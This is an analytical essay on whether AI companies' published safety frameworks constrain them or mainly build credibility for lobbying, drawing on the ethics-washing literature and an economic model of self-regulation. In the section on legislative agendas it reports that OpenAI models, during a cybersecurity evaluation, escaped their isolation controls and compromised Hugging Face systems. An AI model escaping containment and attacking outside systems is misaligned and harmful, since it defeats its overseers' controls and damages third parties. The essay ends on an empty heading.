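# Published AI Safety Commitments as Instruments of Regulatory Influence

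## What AI companies promise, and how a promise can affect a law

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems publish principles, name the dangers that would lead them to hold back a model, and sign pledges with governments. These are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that a company makes about its own conduct without a legal duty to make them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats such commitments as the governance actually in effect for the most capable existing systems. The same companies employ staff to lobby legislators on laws that would apply to them. Do the commitments mainly constrain the companies, or do they mainly give them credibility with the lawmakers, regulators and voters who decide how tightly the law will bind them?

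In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was on the ninth version of its safety policy and had been urging federal and state lawmakers since June to adopt its proposals for regulating advanced AI. On 16 October, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also override some state AI laws, which is known as federal preemption.

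Three days later Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It retired a goal it had met early, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). The new roadmap also included a policy goal, a framework on the pace of AI development due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Meanwhile, safety advocates objected that the draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

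### Three kinds of commitment

A value statement is a company's published account of its principles, or of how it and its models should behave, usually without thresholds or tests. Google's AI Principles are an example. The company writes and interprets the statement and can rewrite it, and outsiders have little to check it against. But a company can add its own check. Anthropic plans to search the logs of its internal AI development for training data that departs from its public Constitution, which describes how its models should behave.

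Safety frameworks are more specific. They name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and describe what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework.

Anthropic published the earliest of these policies in September 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a table with three columns: capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Some thresholds are quite exact. Anthropic will treat the research threshold as crossed if its models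 could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic expects to carry out the plans in the middle column whatever its rivals do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The original policy was stricter on this point. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level.

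People inside Anthropic hold most of the power to interpret the policy. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what it means, and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must also approve. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the results. Outside review of the risk assessment itself is compulsory only if the trustees ask for it, or if a report covers models past the research threshold and Anthropic has redacted it heavily. The board can change the policy after consulting the trustees, provided Anthropic publishes the new text and logs the differences. Changes can make the policy stricter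 or looser. Anthropic's (2026) version history describes an April 2026 change that gave the trustees their power to demand outside review, and an October 2024 change that lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after a round of tests had finished three days late.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels of danger for a short list of "Tracked Categories", including biological and chemical capabilities. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In September 2026 the company applied the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the Astra model could,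 with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in May 2024. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise identifies capability levels at which a model would need extra protections. According to Google's annual responsibility report (2026), an internal forum called Launch Review approves model releases. The company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the company. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's tighter security standard but finds the governance section thin and the whole still reliant on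 internal judgment.

Joint pledges differ from both because a government is a party to them. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In a joint pledge, the company and officials agree on the terms, and the officials can do some of the checking. A company that withdraws may displease the officials but ordinarily would not be fined.

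Rost borrows a definition of accountability that helps to place all three kinds. It requires that outsiders can observe conduct, and that a competent body can demand a justification and impose consequences. Safety frameworks supply a fair amount of the observation and some of the justification, but they are weak on consequences except where a statute has since added them. Companies now tend to explain how they comply with such statutes in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet California's and the European Union's requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also addresses California's law, SB 53, in separate compliance documents. In principle, a company can therefore revise its voluntary framework without changing its compliance documents.

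### Where a law is open to influence

Legislators can attend to only a few of the problems that people bring them, so people first compete to get their problems on the agenda. In October 2026, OpenAI used one of its own failures to do this. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its models had got around the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI presented the incident as a reason for governments to set security standards for the whole industry.

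Next, legislative staff draft the bill, often working from text supplied by outsiders, and a definition or number that enters at this stage can be hard to remove later. For example, the 50-person figure in Anthropic's draft follows the wording of California's laws. Once a bill is public, companies testify at hearings and send letters. They then support it, oppose it or stay silent during committee and full-chamber votes, and they can lobby the governor or president over whether to sign it.

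Once a statute is signed, agencies write the detailed rules, usually after inviting written comments. Anthropic's draft would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and would let the laboratories pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Someone would have to decide who qualifies as independent under those terms. Enforcers must also decide whom to investigate and what to accept as compliance, and an agency with few technical staff may rely on what the companies tell it. Elections affect all these stages, and companies and their executives can help decide who holds office by giving money to campaigns.

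### Five routes from a promise to a law

A promise can lower public demand for rules. People who believe a company is already careful have less reason to press for a law, and a legislator who hears from fewer worried constituents has less reason to spend time on one. In this way, a promise can affect the legislative agenda and elections without any contact between the company and officials.

It can also gain the company access. Officials need technical advice, and they may prefer it from a company that appears responsible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described this as a large part of Anthropic's stated strategy, in which a leading position in AI gives the company access to policymakers in Washington and a chance to argue for adequate regulation. He criticized Anthropic for using that access to propose a bill he judged much weaker than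 the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and feared that it would close off stronger regulation later. A reputation for caution evidently has a drawback as well, since it gives people a standard to hold the company to. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, found that Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, was suddenly on the defensive.

A pledge may take the place of a statute. Officials who can get early access to models by agreement have less need for a law that requires it. Self-regulation forestalls a public law when it makes the law less likely, later or weaker, which can happen even when everyone keeps the pledge. Whether forestalling harms the public depends on what the statute would have contained and whether it would have passed.

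Companies supply the text of statutes too. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty is called codification, and it could make the resulting law weaker or stronger. Legislators who start from a company's document may never consider a duty that no company has thought of. But a working example refutes the objection that a safeguard is impossible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this second effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is feasible, and competition for staff, customers and good press pushes other companies to match it.

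The last way a promise can affect a law is through competitors. A rule that requires what one company already does costs that company little but may cost its rivals a great deal. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of five large developers and notes pushback from some competitors. In its policy, Anthropic calls for sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which would reduce the effect on start-ups but not on rivals of Anthropic's size.

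### Constraint, credibility asset, or both

There are three competing hypotheses about what the promises do, and each leads to different expectations. The first is that they constrain the company, which behaves differently because it made them. The second is that they are credibility assets, valuable because they earn the company trust, access or deference from officials and the public. The third is that they do both.

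| | Constraint | Credibility asset | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | New promises follow new evidence about models | New promises cluster around bills, hearings and scandals | Evidence prompts the promise, and politics sets the date of the announcement |
| Cost | The company gives up revenue, time or computing power | The company promises what it would have done anyway | The company bears costs that officials can see and avoids those they cannot |
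| Wording | Thresholds that outsiders can check, with few exits | Broad terms, internal judges, easy exits | Firm on procedure, loose on when to stop |
| Lobbying positions | The company backs laws that would hold it to its word | The company cites its promises as a reason for weaker law | The company backs laws close to its own practice and resists going further |
| After the threat of law fades | The promise stays and still costs something | The promise lapses or softens | The parts that staff and customers value survive |

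These predictions are harder to apply in practice. A scandal is often both new evidence and a political threat, so timing alone is weak evidence of a company's motive. OpenAI rewrote its framework after both the Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra was nearing the Critical level. Cost is more informative, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which is a serious expense. But OpenAI took it on publicly after a breach, which is also when a company seeking credibility would choose to spend. The third hypothesis is hard to test because almost any mixed record fits it. It is testable only if it includes a prediction about where the costs fall, and the prediction about visible and invisible costs is probably the best test.

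What a company does after the threat of law has faded looks like the most telling evidence, though recruitment complicates it. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, a promise can outlast legislators' interest because it still gives the company credibility with others, such as recruits.

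On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for federal legislation and a set of voluntary steps towards them, which he called a demonstration of belief in the principles. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause is costly, as the constraint hypothesis predicts, but this one appeared in the same essay as a legislative proposal, as the credibility hypothesis predicts. Anthropic's behaviour if Congress lost interest would distinguish between the two hypotheses.

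### Effects, intentions and the word "mainly"

A promise can help a company's lobbyists even if the company did not make it for that purpose. A careful company will earn trust by being careful, whether or not it wants anything from a legislature. People within a large company also have different motives. A safety researcher may draft a threshold out of fear of the technology, and a colleague on the policy team may then find it useful in a meeting. A company's promises can also come to favor it without anyone intending this, because those that turn out to be bad for business are the most likely to disappear in the next revision, and the rest will look as if the company chose them for their benefits.

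Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations are the "north star" for its public policy work, so by its own account the policy is an instrument of influence. The policy can also be a sincere opinion about safety and a real limit on the company's conduct. But sincerity does not settle who should hold the power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, and still objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf's objection is about authority, so no evidence about motive would answer it.

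"Mainly" is the hardest word in the question. In one sense, answering it means estimating how differently the company would have behaved without the promise, and how differently lawmakers would have treated the company. Both are reasonable questions, but the first effect is measured in delayed releases and the second in amended clauses, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

A more workable definition depends on what a company does when a commitment can serve one function without the other. For example, keeping a promise might cost the company real money and win it no favour with officials, or the company might be able to reinterpret the promise without anyone in government noticing. If the company keeps its word in most such cases, the commitment is mainly a constraint. If it usually rewrites the terms and still cites the commitment to legislators, the commitment is mainly a credibility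 asset. The test has to apply to one commitment at a time, over a stated period, because the same company may treat its promises differently.

It also needs cases that outsiders can see, and that evidence will be lopsided. The public may never learn whether a company abandoned a dangerous training run or went ahead with it. Breaches are easiest to detect in promises such as Anthropic's to publish a risk report every three to six months, but these are seldom the hardest promises to keep.

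## The charge of ethics washing

Critics were describing technology companies' promises as a kind of lobbying years before any company published a safety framework. They call the practice ethics washing, which means presenting ethical or safety activity as a substitute for binding constraint, or in a way that exaggerates what a company is doing. The term copies "greenwashing", the same complaint about environmental claims. Delacroix and Wagner (2021) note in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* that a 2016 report by Castlebridge already referred to a "new paradigm of ethics washing". The term spread in 2018 and 2019, as large companies published AI principles and set up advisory boards on them. If the charge is right, such commitments mainly give companies credibility, whatever their wording.

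### How the accusation took shape

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, criticized governments as much as companies. He argued that officials who could not or would not regulate were turning to ethics as the easy option. His main example was the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not just call for the existing Charter to be implemented. He saw a right restated as ethical guidance as only a "potential" right, because nobody can go to court over it. He expected the Commission to act only after frequent and well-publicized violations.

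The Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write the guidelines. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, became the best-known source for the charge. In slides for a European Parliament panel in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organizing and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them.

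For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed members about how the text had changed. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Developers are instead asked to weigh and document tensions between principles. Two researchers, Taylor and Dencik, support Metzinger's account, reporting that corporate members insisted "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". Elettra Bietti quotes the passage in the journal issue *Technology Ethics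 in Action* (2021).

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a student researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, extended the accusation to a whole field of research. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" as a lobbying strategy and had used universities to make the idea respectable. The article distinguishes three ways a government can handle a technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, or restrict or ban its use. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose bans. Microsoft, for instance, lobbied in Washington state for a law requiring measures such as bias tests on facial recognition, in the same year that four American cities banned the technology. On this account, a company that supports a bill may still be ethics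 washing, because it may be trying to avoid a stricter one.

### Four premises

These accusations form an argument with four premises: the promises are too vague or too weak to bind anyone; companies make them when legislation looks likely; officials accept them in place of legislation; and the public is less protected than it would otherwise have been. The evidence is weaker for the later premises.

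The premise that AI ethics commitments are vague has plenty of support. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, calls technology ethics in practice "vague and toothless". Luke Munn, a media scholar whom Hendrix (2022) interviewed for *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, points to more than 80 lists of AI principles from governments, companies and others, most of them vague and often with no mechanism behind them. But vagueness and weakness are different faults. According to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote in an op-ed that the EU guidelines were "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. Klöver and Fanta found them remarkably concrete. The guidelines call on developers, for example, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before building a system, but they set no penalty for developers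 who ignore them.

Safety frameworks have the same weakness in a different form. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is far more exact than any principle of fairness, but Anthropic's own staff mostly decide whether a model has crossed it. Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for a serious or "thick" commitment:

- early and regular participation by outsiders
- a mechanism for independent external oversight
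- transparent decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no substitution of ethics for legal rights
- a clear account of what happens when the commitment and the law conflict

Today's frameworks would probably score better on transparency than the 2018 principles did, but they would score poorly on stability because companies revise them so often.

Ochigame offers a chronology to support the premise about timing. Five large companies each faced a damaging revelation in 2018, and each announced something about AI ethics around that time.

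| Company | Revelation | Ethics announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Private data of over 50 million users reached a political marketing firm (March 2018) | Commitment to ethical AI and a tool to search for bias (May 2018) |
| Google | Pentagon contract for image-analysis software (March 2018) | "Responsible practices" for AI (June 2018) |
| Amazon | Sale of facial recognition to police (May 2018) | Joint funding of a research program on fairness (March 2019) |
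| Microsoft | Contract with US immigration enforcement (June 2018) | Ethical principles for AI (January 2018) |
| IBM | Secret work on facial recognition with New York police (September 2018) | Tool for checking bias in data and models (September 2018) |

Facebook and Google fit the pattern well, but Microsoft and Amazon fit it less well. Microsoft published its principles five months before the revelation about its contract, and Amazon's program came ten months after the news about police sales. The rise of AI principles also began earlier. Green cites a count of 36 prominent documents from governments, companies and other bodies, two of them from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Campaigners were demanding legal restrictions in 2018, but Ochigame does not match the announcements to particular legislative proposals. The chronology is better evidence that companies wanted to repair their reputations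 than that they were trying to prevent a law.

The EU case is the best support for the premise about substitution, because work on ethics there took time away from work on legislation. The expert group also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear of finishing the ethics guidelines late. Klöver and Fanta noted that the delay suited Digitaleurope, a lobby association that saw little need for stricter laws.

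The expert group's guidelines did not permanently replace legislation, as the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade's *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* describes the Act's ban on systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to fundamental rights, and the assessments it requires before high-risk systems reach the market. Red lines therefore did enter European law, five years after the expert group removed them from its guidelines. Metzinger's definition of ethics washing includes delay, so those five years could support the charge. But legislation on that scale takes years in any case, and it is unclear how much sooner the Act would have passed without the guidelines. The Commission may also have paid the guidelines little attention. After it published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs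 more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that it had failed to listen to its own experts.

Wagner's version of the argument raises a different difficulty. If officials turn to ethics because they cannot or do not want to regulate, they might have done nothing even without the companies' promises, which would then be an excuse for inaction rather than its cause.

The last premise, that less protection results, is the hardest to establish. Ochigame's most detailed case concerns S.B. 10, a California bill to abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. The Partnership on AI, founded by Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, drafted a statement for the state's Judicial Council. Researchers at the Media Lab objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix, and so legitimized tools they thought courts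 should not use. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained in a private message that the Partnership would "water down" such objections. In the final version, the Partnership did concede that many experts oppose detaining anyone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing.

The emails are good evidence that an industry body softened its members' advice, but Ochigame does not trace any provision of the law to that advice. The large companies in the Partnership also did not sell such tools. Ochigame thinks this made the concession easy, but it also means they had no product of their own to protect.

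The deleted red lines are a better case, because people who were present can describe the text before and after. But the guidelines were voluntary, so the deletion removed a recommendation and did not take away any legal right from Europeans. Industry also wasn't behind every cut. The group dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in.

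### Ethics bashing, and safeguards with selfish origins

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted much of the charge but thought its supporters had begun to overreach. Bietti uses "ethics bashing" to mean dismissing moral philosophy because companies have misused its vocabulary. Ethics bashers treat ethics as a communications strategy, a rival to politics, or academic overthinking of a practical problem. But a person who calls a corporate ethics board a sham is making a moral argument about what companies owe the public. Choosing between self-regulation, a bias test and a ban also takes moral reasoning, so critics who reject it have less to say about which law they want.

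In the longer 2021 version of the article, Bietti concludes that most of companies' in-house ethics programs are a façade, and gives three reasons. They do society little good, because the company pays for them and sets their limits. They have little value as inquiry, because the people involved usually cannot question what their employer requires. And even good work can make the public less likely to imagine alternatives. Facebook's Oversight Board, in which outside experts rule on disputed posts, may bring some needed transparency, but Bietti expects it to shield the company from regulation and draw attention away from the algorithms that determine what users see.

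A related objection is that a safeguard can work even if a company adopted it for selfish reasons. An example from Ochigame's history is the 2012 paper, led by Cynthia Dwork, that arguably began the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, but that managers at Microsoft encouraged the research because they wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". Who paid for the research doesn't affect whether its definition of fairness is sound. The motive matters more when the company can distort the result, for example by choosing which tests to run or which findings to publish.

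The objection refutes the crude form of the charge, which condemns a company's safeguards simply because they serve its interests. But it does not refute Bietti's point about alternatives, because an effective safeguard can still take the place of a better one. Whether the public loses by this depends, as it does whenever commitments forestall legislation, on the law that might otherwise have passed.

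Wagner later put more weight on cooperation between ethics and law. Delacroix and Wagner argue that each can gain without weakening the other, and they cite healthcare in the United Kingdom as a field where professional ethics and regulation have strengthened each other. The example is encouraging, but it relies on professional institutions that AI development mostly lacks.

Loose use has also made the label less informative. An essay in Public Seminar (2024) calls longtermism, by which it means a focus on far-off consequences, a form of ethics washing because it distracts from present harms. Yet Metzinger, the critic of ethics washing, wanted the EU group to include long-term risks in its guidelines. If both raising a risk and leaving it out count as washing, an observer cannot learn much from the label alone.

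### From principles to safety techniques

Most of this literature concerns statements and boards. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) extends the argument to technical work, including the tests that safety frameworks depend on. Its central distinction comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how file-sharing networks such as Napster dealt with copyright law.

Wu described two ways to reduce the burden of a law. A mechanism of avoidance leaves the law unchanged but lowers the expected penalty, either by making violations harder to detect or by achieving the same effect through conduct the law does not cover. A mechanism of change alters the law so that the conduct attracts a lighter penalty or none. Wu treated computer code mainly as a means of avoidance and lobbying as the main means of change. Yew and Judge argue that technical work can be used for both.

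Their examples of avoidance come from privacy technology. In 2018, Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted data so that Google could learn whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Privacy laws generally cover data that can identify a person, so companies can argue that encrypted data fall outside them. The encryption may protect customers from some intrusions while helping the companies combine more data about them.

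Mechanisms of change matter more for safety frameworks, because many of the relevant laws are still being written. Yew and Judge concentrate on evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and on if-then commitments, their name for the threshold promises in safety frameworks. They describe a loop in how companies defend these promises. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has crossed a threshold, and argue that the public can therefore rely on the voluntary framework. In letters to officials, they also call the science "nascent" and argue that lawmakers should avoid detailed requirements and support more research. That research, some of it funded by companies, makes evaluations look more authoritative, which strengthens the case for relying on the framework.

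This criticism has some merit, but the two claims are compatible. A company can reasonably use an imperfect test for a decision that it can revise in a few months, and still doubt that a legislature should write that test into a statute. The loop becomes suspicious if companies keep calling the science too immature for law while they rely on it to release ever more capable models. Yew and Judge also draw mainly on what companies wrote, which shows how the companies argued but provides little evidence of whether officials agreed.

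Yew and Judge's evidence on officials is more mixed. In 2021, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final text exempts free and open-source systems, though not high-risk ones. Google's request may have influenced the text, but others were asking for exemptions too, so the order of events doesn't establish that it did. Yew and Judge also cite documents in which the European Parliament's archive unit says that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, "ensures" compliance with a set of rules. This is a clear case of officials repeating a company's description of its own safeguard, though the archive unit is separate from the committees that draft legislation.

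Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques are "necessarily ineffective" as protection, or that companies necessarily describe them falsely. An evaluation could catch a dangerous model and also help persuade a legislature to leave evaluations to the companies. Evidence that a technique works therefore does not refute their argument, and a technique may still work even if a company benefits from it. This caution also means that they mostly establish what safety techniques *can* do to regulation, and leave open how often the techniques have done it.

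### Evidence beyond an unflattering coincidence

Critics who accuse a company of ethics washing claim that it exaggerates what it does and that the exaggeration affects the law. These two claims need different kinds of proof.

Biddle and colleagues offer a workable method for assessing the claim about exaggeration. Some definitions of ethics washing they reviewed depend on what a company intends, and others on how it behaves. They chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. Their leading example is an advisory council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help apply its AI Principles. The members were unpaid, would have met four times a year, and could only make recommendations, which Google's engineers could ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days of criticism over its membership, apparently without disrupting any of its other work.

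In their view, an ethics office has power if it helps the company deal with uncertainty, if it is hard to replace, and if closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main business. Even a powerful office can be part of ethics washing if it has too few staff, or if managers skip its reviews when a deadline is close. A useful record of a safety framework would therefore list each time the framework conflicted with a launch date and what happened, since cases where a model passed its tests and launched on schedule reveal very little.

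The claim about law needs evidence from the government's side. The best evidence would be a clause that officials weakened or dropped, and a memo, amendment or testimony in which they cite a company's promise as the reason. The red lines case has a known change to a text and witnesses to the pressure behind it, but the text was not law. The S.B. 10 case has internal emails, but they come from the people who gave advice, not the officials who received it.

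Timing can help support the charge if an investigator accounts for coincidence. Large AI companies often publish safety material, and legislatures consider many AI bills, so some announcements will fall close to a hearing by chance. An investigator should define "close" in advance, include announcements made when there was little legislative activity, and compare companies that a bill would cover with those it would not. Ochigame's chronology includes none of these safeguards, which is why Microsoft's early principles pose such a problem for it.

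Internal documents are the usual way to prove intent, but intentions can change after the documents are written. In a private meeting in early 2019, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort. Both claimed that they had begun with nobler aims, and Ito thought the Partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". If they were right, a company could make a promise sincerely and be ethics washing two years later, so a memo from one year would not prove its intent in the other.

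## The economics of self-regulation under threat of law

Critics of ethics washing hold that promises take the place of laws and that the public loses protection as a result. Economists have studied both claims without having to settle what anyone intended. They start from the fact that laws are hard to obtain, because people who want one must learn about the problem, find each other, agree on a demand and lobby for it. A company that sees such a campaign coming can volunteer just enough protection that the campaign no longer seems worth the trouble. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, models this strategy. In the model, a company acting only to avoid a law can still leave nobody worse off.

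### How a company forestalls a law

The model concerns pollution and has three stages. In the first, identical companies decide how far to cut their emissions voluntarily. In the second, consumers see these cuts and decide whether to organize. If they do, both sides lobby, and their spending determines how strict the law will be. In the third, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules apply. Because the companies move first, they can consider how consumers would respond to each level of voluntary cuts before choosing one.

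A simplified version, with one company and a fixed legal standard, shows the logic. Let m be the level of safety that a law would require and x the level that the company adopts voluntarily. The public gains B(m) from the law or B(x) from the voluntary measure, and pays k to organize for the law. Campaigning would improve its protection by B(m) − B(x), so it stays passive when

B(m) − B(x) ≤ k.

The company picks the smallest x that meets this condition, since any further effort costs money and prevents nothing.

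Suppose a safety level z is worth B(z) = 10√z to the public, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The law would set m = 100, which is worth 100, and campaigning for it would cost the public 30. The company must therefore provide a benefit of at least 70, and because 10√49 = 70, it chooses x = 49. If each unit of safety costs the company 0.5, it pays 24.5 instead of 50. The public nets 70 either way, because the voluntary measure provides 30 less benefit than the law but saves the 30 it would spend on the campaign.

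So the company provides about half the safety that the law would have required, but the public is no worse off, because people's savings on campaigning exactly offset the weaker protection. The company keeps the 25.5 it saves on safety.

The voluntary measure still falls short of an ideal standard. Before campaign costs, the combined gain to the public and the company is 10√z − 0.5z, which is largest at z = 100, the level in the law. A regulator who could impose that standard at no cost would produce a combined gain of 50. The voluntary measure produces 45.5, and the law produces only 20 once the public has paid for the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues accept that self-regulation can take an industry further from the ideal, but they think it is more useful to compare it with what people would actually have got from politics.

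The cost of campaigning also determines how much the company offers. If k were 10, the company would have to choose x = 81, and if k were 100 or more, it would not have to do anything. Voluntary effort therefore tends to rise with the threat of a law. In the full model, this may not hold when campaigning is very cheap, because the public then demands so much that the company would rather skip the voluntary measure and fight the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that government subsidies for consumer advocates could leave consumers worse off.

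They tested the link between threat and effort using American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which were unregulated at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to two large environmental groups had lower releases relative to the value of goods shipped. After allowing for pollution's own effect on membership, they estimated that one extra member per thousand residents was associated with releases about 5% below the average. This fits the theory, but environmentalists can also influence a factory as its customers, neighbours or employees, and the data don't identify a law that would otherwise have passed.

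### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the company cannot reverse its voluntary measure. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind steps like building cleaner equipment into a factory, or selling an environmental group the right to decide how a forest is logged. They write that a technology that does not bind the company "has no commitment value and thus no strategic effect". A published policy that a board can amend is a much weaker commitment than new factory equipment.

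When the measure binds, the public does even better in the full model than in the simplified example. The company's voluntary cuts become a floor, so a later campaign would cost less and end in a higher total standard. To keep people from campaigning, the company has to leave them as well off as that campaign would. This stronger result requires that lobbying by one side have little effect on how well additional lobbying by the other side works.

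People must also be able to see what the company is doing. Outsiders can check whether an AI company has published a risk report, but they usually can't tell how strictly its staff applied a threshold, so a company that claimed 49 and delivered less would still keep the public passive.

The model also assumes that consumers are identical and all share the cost of campaigning. In practice, a few organizations campaign and millions of people benefit. A person who would never have joined the campaign loses the extra 30 of protection and saves no campaign costs, so a result that holds for the public as a whole may not hold for most of its members.

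The benchmark also depends on how likely the law was. If the campaign had only an even chance of success, the expected improvement from it would be half as large, and the company could forestall the campaign with x = 16. The public would then net 40, which is more than the 20 it could expect from campaigning against a company that had done nothing, but well below the 70 it nets when the law is certain to pass.

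### A promise that the company can weaken

In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, Lyon argued that self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public because activists can always campaign later, with the resources they saved. But a later campaign may need more resources, because volunteers move on to other causes, donors lose interest, and legislators who had set aside time for a bill use that time for something else.

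A variation on the example, not part of the original model, shows how much this matters. Suppose the company promises an effort of x = 49, the campaign disperses, and reviving it would cost 60. The company can now cut its effort to x = 16, which is worth 40 to the public. A law would add 60, which is no more than the new campaign would cost.

| | Safety level | Company's cost | Public's benefit | Campaign cost | Public's net gain |
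|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law after a campaign | 100 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Promise that lasts | 49 | 24.5 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Promise cut after the campaign disperses | 16 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The public ends up with 40 instead of the 70 it would have had by campaigning at the start. A public that foresaw this would campaign immediately, so the harm occurs only if people overestimate how long the promise will last. That seems quite possible when a company announces a policy prominently and revises it in a long document two years later.

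But breaking a promise can lower the cost of campaigning, since it gives campaigners a scandal and a clear villain. If public anger reduced that cost to 20, the company would need an effort of x = 64 to keep people passive, and cutting its effort to 16 would bring on the law it had hoped to avoid. How much a revocable promise endangers the public depends largely on which effect is stronger. Openly abandoning a promise probably causes more anger than making a series of small amendments, and AI companies mostly change their safety frameworks by amendment.

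### Activists, regulators and rivals

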